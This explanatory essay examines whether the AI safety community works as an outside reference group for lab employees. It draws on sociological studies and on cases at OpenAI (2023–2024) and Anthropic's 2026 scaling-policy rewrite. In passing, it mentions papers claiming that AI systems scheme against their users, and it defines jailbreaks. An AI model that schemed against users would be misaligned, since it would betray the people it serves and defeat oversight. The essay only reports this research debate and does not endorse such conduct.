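# The AI safety research community as an outside reference group for employees of AI companies

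## What a reference group is, and who makes up the AI safety community

AI safety is research on how to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence, including people losing control of systems more capable than they are. Many AI safety researchers work for the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. People in the field usually call these companies labs. These researchers often belong to a wider community that includes nonprofits, universities, grantmakers and a few government bodies. Its members post on the same forums, do the same fellowships, attend the same workshops and write papers together even when they work for different companies.

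A safety researcher at a lab therefore has two groups whose good opinion may matter. Suppose the company shortens its testing of a new model to meet a launch date. Managers may think the decision reasonable, and a researcher with no other comparison may come to agree. A researcher who will have to explain the decision to friends at a nonprofit next week may be less likely to agree. The outside community might therefore hold lab employees to standards that their employers do not set. But the labs employ many of the community's members, some of its donors have a stake in the labs, and outside researchers often need a lab's permission to study its models. These ties could lead the community to adopt the labs' own standards.

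Sociologists and social psychologists have studied divided loyalties of this kind since the 1940s, mainly using the idea of a reference group.

### Reference groups

A reference group is a group whose standards a person uses to judge their own conduct, whether or not they belong to it. Herbert Hyman, an American social psychologist, coined the term in 1942 while studying how people rank their own status. In *Reflections on Reference Groups* (1960), Hyman recalled that he could not tell in advance whom people would compare themselves with, so he had to ask them. Over half named particular individuals rather than a wider category.

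In 1952, Harold Kelley distinguished two functions of reference groups. A group has a comparative function when people use it as a standard of comparison. For example, a researcher at OpenAI who wonders whether her team does enough testing might look at what the equivalent team at Anthropic publishes. A group has a normative function when people take their values from it. Kelley tied this function to enforcement, in which members give or withhold approval depending on whether they see someone conform. According to the encyclopedia article *Reference Groups*, one group can serve both functions, and its norms can determine whom members may compare themselves with.

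Some sociologists thought the term "reference group" covered too much. Shibutani (1955), in *Reference Groups as Perspectives*, distinguished the groups people compare themselves with, the groups they want to join, and the groups whose outlook they adopt, and he wanted to keep the term for the last kind. He thought of these groups as audiences, so when someone's behavior baffles the people nearby, knowing who else they are trying to impress can help explain it. Shibutani also argued that the boundaries of these social worlds depend more on communication than on geography or formal membership. This fits the AI safety community, which did much of its early talking on the internet.

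In 1950, Robert Merton and Alice Kitt brought the idea of reference groups to a wide audience of sociologists and added the concept of anticipatory socialization, in which people start to adopt the norms of a group they hope to join. A student may absorb the AI safety community's norms because they want its respect, or a young researcher may absorb a lab's norms because they want a job there.

This literature also includes the hypothesis that the attitudes people hold reflect their reference group, while the attitudes they express reflect the group they belong to. A membership group can reward and punish its members even if they don't admire it. If the hypothesis is right, a lab employee's public silence is poor evidence of what they think. Alvin Gouldner drew a related distinction in 1957 between "cosmopolitans", who look to their profession, and "locals", who look to their employer, though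 later studies often found that professional and organisational commitment go together.

Hyman warned that invoking a reference group proves nothing until someone has measured its influence. For a group to influence someone, that person has to identify with it, know that it has a norm on the matter, perceive that norm correctly, and accept that the group has a right to apply it. A lab employee may read the safety forums daily and still think that a product launch is none of the community's business. Or the community may be split, so that there is no clear norm to follow. Hyman's analysis of survey data from the 1952 American election suggests that proximity at least helps people know that a group has a norm. Among people outside the unions, those in northern manufacturing areas were the most aware that union members had a voting norm, and those in the agricultural South were the least aware.

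Kuhn (1964) noted in *The Reference Group Reconsidered* that researchers defined reference groups by psychological identification but mostly measured them by asking people which social category they put themselves in. In his view, nobody had yet verified that the answers showed identification. The evidence for AI companies is even more indirect, because it consists largely of public statements, resignations, forum posts and policy documents, from which one has to infer whose opinion counted.

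### Two studies of students

The best-known study of a reference group's influence took place at Bennington College, a small, newly founded women's college in Vermont where Theodore Newcomb taught from 1934 to 1941. *Theodore Mead Newcomb*, a memoir from the National Academies Press, describes the students as unrelievedly "upper crust". Most came from conservative families, but the campus was much more liberal. Newcomb interviewed students and tested their attitudes repeatedly between 1935 and 1939. According to Dooley et al. (2021), most of the 525 students in his sample held more liberal values at graduation than on arrival.

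Preferences in the 1936 presidential election illustrate the size of the shift. Among freshmen, 62% favoured the Republican, Alf Landon, close to the 66% of their parents who did. Among juniors and seniors, only 15% favoured him, and 30% preferred the Socialist or the Communist candidate.

All of these women were members of the college, but not all of them treated it as a reference group. Students who wanted standing on campus tended to adopt its attitudes, and classmates gave the most prestige to the less conservative students. Several who stayed conservative still looked to their families as their reference group. Newcomb concluded that a student's attitudes followed the group she had adopted, and that living on campus did not by itself determine which group that was.

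The change also lasted. Newcomb and his colleagues returned to the graduates around 1960, and Duane Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Newcomb published another follow-up in 1991. In the 1984 election, the Bennington women favoured the Democrat by about three to one, while other college-educated women of the same age favoured the Republican by a similar margin. Those who had kept their liberal views by 1960 tended to have husbands and friends who shared them. The attitudes therefore probably needed continuing support from people close to the women, although the women had chosen those husbands and friends themselves.

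Newcomb's findings at Bennington call for caution. He helped to organise student political groups and a teachers' union at the college, so he was not just an observer. Also, nobody assigned students to attend Bennington or to care what people there thought of them.

Alberta and Sidney Siegel got closer to an experiment in 1957 by using a university housing lottery. They followed 28 women who all wanted, at the end of their first year, to live in the "Row" houses. These were former sorority houses with high status, and their residents scored relatively high on a questionnaire about authoritarian and ethnocentric attitudes. The lottery gave places to 9 of the women. A year later, 11 of the other 19 still wanted to move to the Row, while 8 had come to prefer the housing they had. The Siegels gave the women the questionnaire before and after that year. Authoritarian attitudes declined least among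 those who lived on the Row, more among those who lived elsewhere but still wanted to move there, and most among those who had stopped wanting to.

Chance decided who lived on the Row, so the difference between the 9 and the 19 is decent evidence (for such a small sample) that an assigned group changes people's attitudes, even if they would rather be somewhere else. The 8 women who changed their minds about where they wanted to live weren't selected by chance. They may have been drifting away from Row attitudes anyway, and may have liked their new housemates for that reason. The influence of a chosen group is harder to isolate than that of an assigned one, and this hasn't become much easier since. *A Model of Normative Influence* (Keating, 2014) proposed that conformity depends on both membership and reference, and found some preliminary support, but a later experiment added none.

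The Siegels' result comes from dormitories, which are very different from AI companies, but it suggests that a researcher who joins a lab and keeps the outside community as a reference group would probably still move some distance towards their colleagues' views.

### The AI safety community

The community developed outside universities because most academics did not take its subject seriously. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article from late 2025, traces the modern field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. Many prominent researchers, it reports, credit his writings with drawing them in. A few established academics followed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published his thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips in 2003, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre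 at Berkeley in 2016. But David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had considered the work "very fringe".

In the 2010s DeepMind, and later OpenAI, offered these researchers time, money and prestige that universities could not match. Other researchers set up nonprofits, often with money from donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most cost-effective ways of doing good. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and is also the main funder of Transformer. The community therefore shares its origins with the labs' safety teams and was not an established profession before the companies appeared.

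Ideas and reputations spread through the community by four main channels, of which the forums are the most public. LessWrong is an open discussion site where many alignment researchers post their work, sometimes before or instead of publishing it formally. The Alignment Forum is its more selective offshoot, and writers must win "significant trust" from existing members to join. The moderators say that working on alignment for a living is not enough, so a job at a lab does not by itself secure membership, at least officially.

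Newcomers usually join the community through fellowships. The best known is MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, many of whom work at AI labs. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and by late 2025 its admission rate was close to Harvard's. Workshops bring together people who may work for competing companies. Some of them then co-author papers that state a shared position, which makes it easier for others to see when a company departs from it.

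In a 2024 paper, Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four areas where this happens: web forums and career advising, the forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. These overlap only partly with the channels above, because Ahmed and her colleagues were interested in how the community forms and spreads its beliefs, whereas workshops and joint papers matter here because they let people from different employers judge one another.

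They describe influence passing from the community into the labs through people's careers. A student joins a reading group, finds the forums, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job at a company that builds language models, but still reads the forums in the evening. According to a summary published by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, where Ahmed presented the research, the community's views stay in circulation because its members are spread across industry, academia and policy organisations.

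Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has described influence running the other way, from a company to outside researchers. He called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what computations a model performs internally) "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and of grantmakers associated with the company. This is one critic's explanation, and the surge may have other causes. But if he is even partly right, a lab can shape what outside researchers consider good work without instructing anyone.

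The social ties are unusually close. Transformer found that a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area would almost certainly have close friends, coworkers and romantic partners in their own office or at a frontier lab. One person can also have ties to several organizations. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, grew out of that center. By the time of the article, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled such ties in good faith.

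This closeness could strengthen or weaken the community's influence on lab employees. Kelley's normative function depends on approval that people care about, and few people can ignore the disapproval of a housemate or spouse. A lab employee embedded in the community therefore has a lot to lose by doing things its members disapprove of. But the same ties make it unpleasant for other members to say that a friend's employer has behaved badly, and risky if they might one day work there themselves.

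Closeness also limits whose views the community hears, so it can be wrong even when it is quite independent of the labs. Krueger wrote in 2023 that when he asked safety researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual machine learning venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Another group of researchers worried in 2025 that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers claiming that AI systems scheme against their users, and that these authors might over-interpret what they saw.

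### Four tests, and the problem of selection

If the AI safety community is an independent source of standards for lab employees, its standards should sometimes differ from what the labs want, and the difference should be visible in people's behavior. If it mostly follows the labs, its standards should change when theirs do. Four tests help distinguish the two cases.

A standard's origin suggests that the community is an independent anchor if people outside a company argued for the standard before the company adopted it, or if they hold the company to a standard it never adopted. The community looks more like an echo if its idea of responsible behaviour follows the company's latest policy and loosens when the policy does. This test is messy to apply because the community and the labs have shared roots, and lab employees write many of the influential forum posts. A standard that a lab employee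 first proposed can still count as external if the community would keep applying it after the lab changed its position.

The test of conflict is whether employees keep to the community's standard when their employer wants otherwise. Cases where the community and the company agree reveal very little, because either could be producing the behaviour, and criticism of a rival company reveals only slightly more. The informative cases are those where employees apply the standard to their own employer, at some risk to their pay or position. Employees who only echo the standard would stay silent or reinterpret it so that their employer had met it all along. Silence is ambiguous, though, because people don't always express the attitudes they hold. Labs review what their staff publish, and an employee may object internally without outsiders knowing.

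The third test, consequence, comes from Kelley's point about reward and punishment. It is whether the community's judgment changed a decision or had a penalty for anyone. A company might reverse a policy, lose staff or find it harder to recruit, and an individual might lose the respect of peers. If a dispute produces several hundred comments but policy, invitations and job applications stay the same, the normative function is weak. This failing is different from capture, because a community can judge a lab freely and severely and still be ignored.

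Dependence concerns whether the community could judge freely, given who pays, who hires and who grants access. Access dependence, an outside researcher's reliance on a lab's permission to see models, data or staff, is the least visible kind, because the researcher may avoid putting the relationship at risk without ever being threatened. Such ties show only that a judgment could have been distorted. The best evidence of independence is a judgment that went against the interests of whoever supplied the money or access, and that didn't lose the critic either one. A string of favourable judgments from dependent reviewers is much harder to interpret, because the labs may have earned them.

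Even a clear pass on all four tests would not rule out selection. People with strong convictions about AI risk tend to join the safety community, and the same convictions lead some of them to work at the labs. When one of them resigns over a broken safety promise, they might have done so without the community's influence, because they may have held that standard before they encountered the community. Selection also affects who stays. If employees who disagree with a company leave, those who remain will seem to have conformed even if nobody has changed their mind.

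Newcomb could answer part of this objection because he had measured his students' views when they arrived, and the Siegels could because a lottery had assigned their subjects to groups. Nobody assigns AI researchers to communities by lottery, and hardly anyone has measured their views before they joined. If employees took a position only after outside peers had argued for it, the community looks more like a cause. Comparing employees of the same lab who have close ties to the community with those who have none also helps, though the two groups will differ in other ways. The strongest evidence would come from standards that did not exist when people joined, such as an expectation about how a company should announce that it is dropping a commitment. Employees must have worked out such a standard on the job or learned it from someone else, and forum posts and open letters sometimes show who.

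## OpenAI staff between employer and outside community, November 2023 to June 2024

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in November 2023 the nonprofit's board could still dismiss the chief executive of the business it controlled. On Friday 17 November it removed Sam Altman, alleging that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". By the end of Monday nearly all of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to leave if he was not reinstated, and he returned within days. Over the next year many of the company's safety researchers left. Some criticised it in public, and their departures exposed the contracts that had kept former employees quiet.

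### The staff letter

The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and follow Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to a new AI group at Microsoft, which had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees. They wanted the remaining directors to resign and Altman to return. The number of signatories rose on Monday from over 500 in the morning (Shontell, 2023, *The OpenAI saga is far from over*) to more than 700 of 770 employees by evening (Jones, 2023, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*). The final figure for the day was 747, or 97% of the company (The Irish Times, 2023, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*).

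Staff had strong reasons to sign the letter whatever they thought about how a powerful AI company should answer to its board, so their signatures may not mean that they decisively chose their employer over any outside standard on that question, even though it looks that way.

Money was probably the largest factor. Thrive Capital and possibly other investors were due to buy employees' shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The investors had not yet wired the money, and Shontell thought the deal would almost certainly fail without Altman. *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, Sohail's summary of reporting by Business Insider, says that a typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years, on top of a base salary that usually started at $300,000. One employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were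 at stake. Shontell also understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped to draft the letter, in which case it was not purely a staff initiative.

Microsoft's offer made it low-risk for employees to threaten to leave. Nobody who signed had to resign, and anyone who did apparently had a job waiting. Current and former employees later called the threat a bluff, and one said that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft. Microsoft's promise to match their pay was only verbal. Staff on US visas also worried that their right to stay in the country could depend on OpenAI surviving. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered jobs to OpenAI employees whose immigration status was at risk.

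Some employees also felt pressure from colleagues. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign the letter, said in a podcast interview the following year that he had felt it. He agreed that the board should go, but objected that the signatories had not asked for an independent replacement.

Signing the letter that demanded the board's resignation is weak evidence of what a signer believed. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it three days after he and other directors removed Altman. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also signed. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, reports her later testimony that Altman had once told her, wrongly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said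 no. If that exchange came before November 2023, she signed despite having a safety-related reason to distrust him.

It is also unclear what the outside community's standard would have required. One of Hyman's conditions for a group's influence is that the person knows the group has a norm on the matter. The board had not clearly explained why it fired Altman. An employee who worried about AI risk could have thought that the directors were protecting the nonprofit's mission, but could also have feared that they were about to push OpenAI's staff into Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would oversee them.

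### What a count of nine people can show

While the list of signatories was still growing, a LessWrong commenter compared it with the author list of an OpenAI safety paper on automated interpretability, which uses one language model to explain what the parts of another do. Five of the ten authors had signed. One of the others had already left OpenAI and could not have signed, so the fairer figure is five out of nine, or 56%. Across the whole company, about 700 of 770 employees had signed by then, or 91%.

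Suppose the nine authors were no different from their colleagues, so that each had a 9% chance of not signing. The probability that four or more of them would be missing from the list is then

$$\sum_{k=4}^{9}\binom{9}{k}(0.09)^k(0.91)^{9-k}\approx 0.006$$

That is roughly 1 in 170, so it is reasonable to suspect that these authors really were more reluctant.

The result depends heavily on one or two people, though. The probability of a gap at least that large rises to about 4% if one of the four missing authors signed later, and to about 19% if two did. Late signatures are quite plausible, because the list grew from about 700 names to 747, which left only 23 employees who hadn't signed.

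The calculation also assumes that the nine people decided independently, which they almost certainly didn't. They had worked on a paper together, and a single conversation could have kept several of them off the list. The commenter chose the paper without announcing a plan in advance. Someone who checked 20 unremarkable groups of nine would have about an 11% chance of finding at least one result this extreme.

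Even if we ignore all of this, a 95% confidence interval for the signing rate among people like these authors runs from about 21% to 86%. At the top of that range, they would have signed at nearly the same rate as everyone else at OpenAI. If there was a real difference, the authors may have cared more about the outside safety community's opinion, but they may also have been loyal to Sutskever, who helped to lead OpenAI's alignment work.

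### Departures and exit agreements

William Saunders resigned in February 2024 from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He announced his resignation on LessWrong and described some of his work, but gave no reason for leaving. In April OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, reportedly for leaking information. By his own account, he had shared a memo with the board about OpenAI's poor security, and the company told him that it would only have given him a warning if he had not written it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, resigned the same month because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly.

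Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team together, left in mid-May. Fortune (2024) reported that their departures had raised questions about whether the safety team was being hollowed out. Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts, which a LessWrong writer collected in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024). He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about its priorities "for quite some time", that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Departures continued over the summer, and by late August Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman, who had taken over Superalignment in May.

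Most of these people had said little in public about why they left, and LessWrong readers had begun to suspect that a contract was keeping them quiet. In one thread, a user proposed that funders should compensate Kokotajlo for refusing to sign an exit agreement. Kokotajlo confirmed that he had refused. He had wanted to stay free to criticise the company, and he estimated that the equity he gave up had been worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. The readers did not know the agreement's terms. One guessed, correctly, that employees had to sign it to cash out their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Another assumed that Kokotajlo had lost only shares he had not yet earned, as people usually do when they quit.

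Participants in the thread also argued about what the community should expect of people who leave labs. One thought that signing a nondisclosure agreement with a major AI company should probably rule a person out of leading work in AI safety. Another, who strongly disagreed, had signed several such agreements with OpenAI, and they only protected confidential information. He argued that a secret promise never to criticise the company was much worse, because other people might take the signer's silence as approval. The first participant then narrowed the claim. This norm was taking shape in public after the people it applied to had joined the labs, so they could not simply have brought it with them. But Kokotajlo had already acted on his own version of it, and he afterwards received approval and an offer of money on the forum.

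On 17 May Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that she had seen the agreement. In a passage quoted on Willison's blog (Willison, 2024), she wrote that it barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and that even acknowledging its existence was a violation. People who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested equity.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that the company was already fixing its paperwork. Business Insider reported that Vox then published leaked documents that cast doubt on whether he had not known, including incorporation papers he had signed in April 2023. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promises not to criticise the company, except where the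 promise was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress caused.

The reversal came six days after Piper's first article. It is hard to say how much the safety community contributed. The forum had helped draw attention to a named person who had made a sacrifice by refusing to sign, but its members were guessing about the contract until a journalist obtained it. Current employees also complained internally after reading the story, but the prospect of losing millions of dollars in equity was reason enough to object, without any outside standard.

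The forum was more useful for finding out who was still bound by a non-disparagement agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong post from the end of May, estimated that over 500 people might have signed one. Only five had publicly reported being released. The post also listed former employees now working in AI policy or safety evaluation, and asked anyone who was free to speak to say so, which would make the silence of the others more informative. Several people replied that they had never signed, and their names were taken off the list. One former employee said OpenAI had released him from the promise not to criticise it, but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret, so he had to ask for permission before he could tell anyone. Piper commented that, after hearing from many former employees, she was confident OpenAI had released nearly everyone.

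Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI and gone on to lead research at METR, replied that she had signed the agreement. She had assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and did not think fear of losing money had affected her decisions. But she and many other researchers had felt unable to share honest criticism of labs with anyone beyond a few people they trusted. She thought the main causes were confidentiality agreements, a wish to be seen as neutral experts, and the informal power of the labs, which could lose interest in working with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. None of these causes depended on an exit agreement, and they remained after OpenAI released its former staff from theirs.

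### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the companies know a lot about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to tell governments about them. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

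1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. They should set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They should let current and former employees raise concerns with those bodies or the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
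4. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth was the most contentious. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that some kind of whistleblower protection made sense, but he thought this version would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they saw fit. He argued that lab leaders had long tolerated employees who talked publicly about AI catastrophe, on the understanding that they kept confidential information to themselves, and that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they broke that understanding. People who all took AI risk seriously disagreed about disclosure, so the community had no settled standard that an employee could simply follow.

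The list of signatories shows who would accept the risk of signing.

| Employer | Current, named | Current, anonymous | Former, named | Former, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No current OpenAI employee signed the letter by name. The five named signatories from OpenAI (Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler) had all left the company, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. The only named signatory still working at one of the companies was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic. He said at the time that he had nothing to warn about at either company, and he signed partly to make clear that the letter was not just about OpenAI. So no signatory was openly criticising their current employer. The four anonymous OpenAI employees came closest, and they amounted to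 about half a percent of the company's November 2023 headcount.

The letter also contained little detail about what had gone wrong. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that the accompanying New York Times story had only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested the signatories' confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin. That is plausible, but it also means outsiders could not tell whether a warning was well founded.

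### Speaking after leaving

Nearly everyone who openly criticized OpenAI in this period had left the company, and the pattern continued. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve former employees asked a court for permission to file a brief accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots.

These people may have held the community's standards throughout and only become free to voice them when they left. In that case the community sustained the standards but couldn't protect anyone who applied them openly at work. They may instead have adopted the standards more fully after leaving, once their friends and future employers were people who admired criticism of OpenAI. Or those who left may have had the strongest convictions all along, which is again the problem of selection.

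The critics' actions before they left help a little in choosing between these explanations. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had seemed to agree but little had changed. Leike described a long-running disagreement with the leadership, and Aschenbrenner took his memo to the board. These accounts suggest that the critics already held their standards at work and argued for them in private. But the critics gave all of these accounts afterwards, and none shows whether the standards came from the outside community or from the person's own reading and temperament.

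OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged people from speaking just when they would otherwise have been freest to do so. Employees who had kept quiet to protect their jobs had to stay quiet after leaving to keep their shares. Kokotajlo could hold to his standard only by giving up most of what his family owned, so it is not surprising that few others did.

The company's safety work also suffers if employees act on outside standards mostly by resigning, because the company loses the people most likely to object to its next decision.

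However, pressure from inside can work. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes a case where it did, based on internal Slack messages. Also in 2026, employees of several labs signed public letters while still working there. The pattern of 2024 may therefore reflect the risks people faced then more than anything permanent about lab employees.

### What OpenAI and the law have changed

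OpenAI responded to the Right to Warn letter by defending its safety record and agreeing that "rigorous debate is crucial". It had also created a hotline for employees to raise concerns anonymously. The hotline and the new exit paperwork partly met the letter's first two demands. But the signatories wanted a channel to regulators and independent experts, which a company-run hotline did not provide, and OpenAI did not promise to tolerate the disclosure of confidential information.

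California went further with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

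This largely addresses the letter's complaint that whistleblower laws did not cover risks that were not illegal, but the protection is narrower than the signatories asked for. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a problem may not be covered. It does not protect someone who goes to a journalist, to an outside organisation such as METR, or to LessWrong. A researcher can therefore report a concern to the attorney general with legal protection, but cannot safely show confidential information to peers at other organisations to ask whether the concern is well founded.

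The issue returned at OpenAI in October 2026, when the company fired three safety staff who had helped investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

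## The LessWrong dispute over Anthropic's dropped pause commitment, 2026

Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise in February 2026. The employee who had led the change stayed at the company and defended the decision at length on LessWrong, whereas most of OpenAI's critics in 2024 had spoken only after leaving. Several of his colleagues joined the argument there or on X. Readers disagreed about whether the new policy was better, but they argued just as hard about what Anthropic's staff had led them to believe about the old one.

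### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, the first policy of its kind from an AI company. The RSP set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model would need at each level. Anthropic came to call these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for instance, includes filters to stop a model from helping people who have basic scientific training make biological weapons. It also includes protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it.

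In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the key passage of the 2023 policy, in which Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind.

The promise always had exceptions. Anthropic could revise the policy, and the 2023 version let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception. It might now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were therefore conditional in principle.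 Few readers would have guessed this from the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which describes the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic had also been changing details of its safety policy. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders.

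Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite.

| | Before | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to pause; delay in some cases that depend on competitors |
| Security against state-backed thieves | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Set out two levels ahead | Set out for the next level only |
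| Safety goals | Tied to capability levels | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap, explicitly non-binding |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some internal models |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats the company's explanation for dropping the pause commitment, which is that risk depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its influence. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors had weaker ones, whereas it now starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt strict ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

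Williams and Freund disliked the update at first, mainly because it dropped the pause commitment. They came to like it more, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and partly because no other company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. They still worried that the eleven other companies with similar policies would weaken theirs too without adopting the new reports.

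### Karnofsky's case

Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs). He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its RSP. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on the day of the release, Karnofsky (2026) took "significant responsibility" for the change and said he had been pushing for it for about a year.

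He wrote that RSPs were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's original description of RSPs included an escape clause for companies whose competitors rushed ahead. A company that used the clause was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

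Karnofsky judged the old policy by its effect on the people who had to carry it out. He thought it had worked well for making Claude resistant to jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. That work took cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he doubted that Anthropic would have managed it without a public target. The policy worked less well for ASL-3 security, because staff disagreed about what the target was. He thought it did harm at the levels above ASL-3. Most people understood those levels to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing it within two years. He saw no way to achieve that without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. Staff could try long shots, or make small improvements and hope that the deadline never came. He compared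 the new Roadmap to aiming for a personal best, which he said makes a runner faster than aiming for a world record.

The impossible targets also put pressure on Anthropic's assessment of its own models. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the RSP would have required a pause or slowdown, which could have been extremely damaging. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models were not capable enough to cross a threshold, or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the temptation to make them.

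Karnofsky argued that a pause could fail to alert the world to the danger, because there is a "grey zone", possibly a very large one, in which a company cannot show that its model is safe but also cannot convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in this zone would seem to be raising a false alarm, and he thought some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. He could imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but he had little confidence that anyone could define them in advance.

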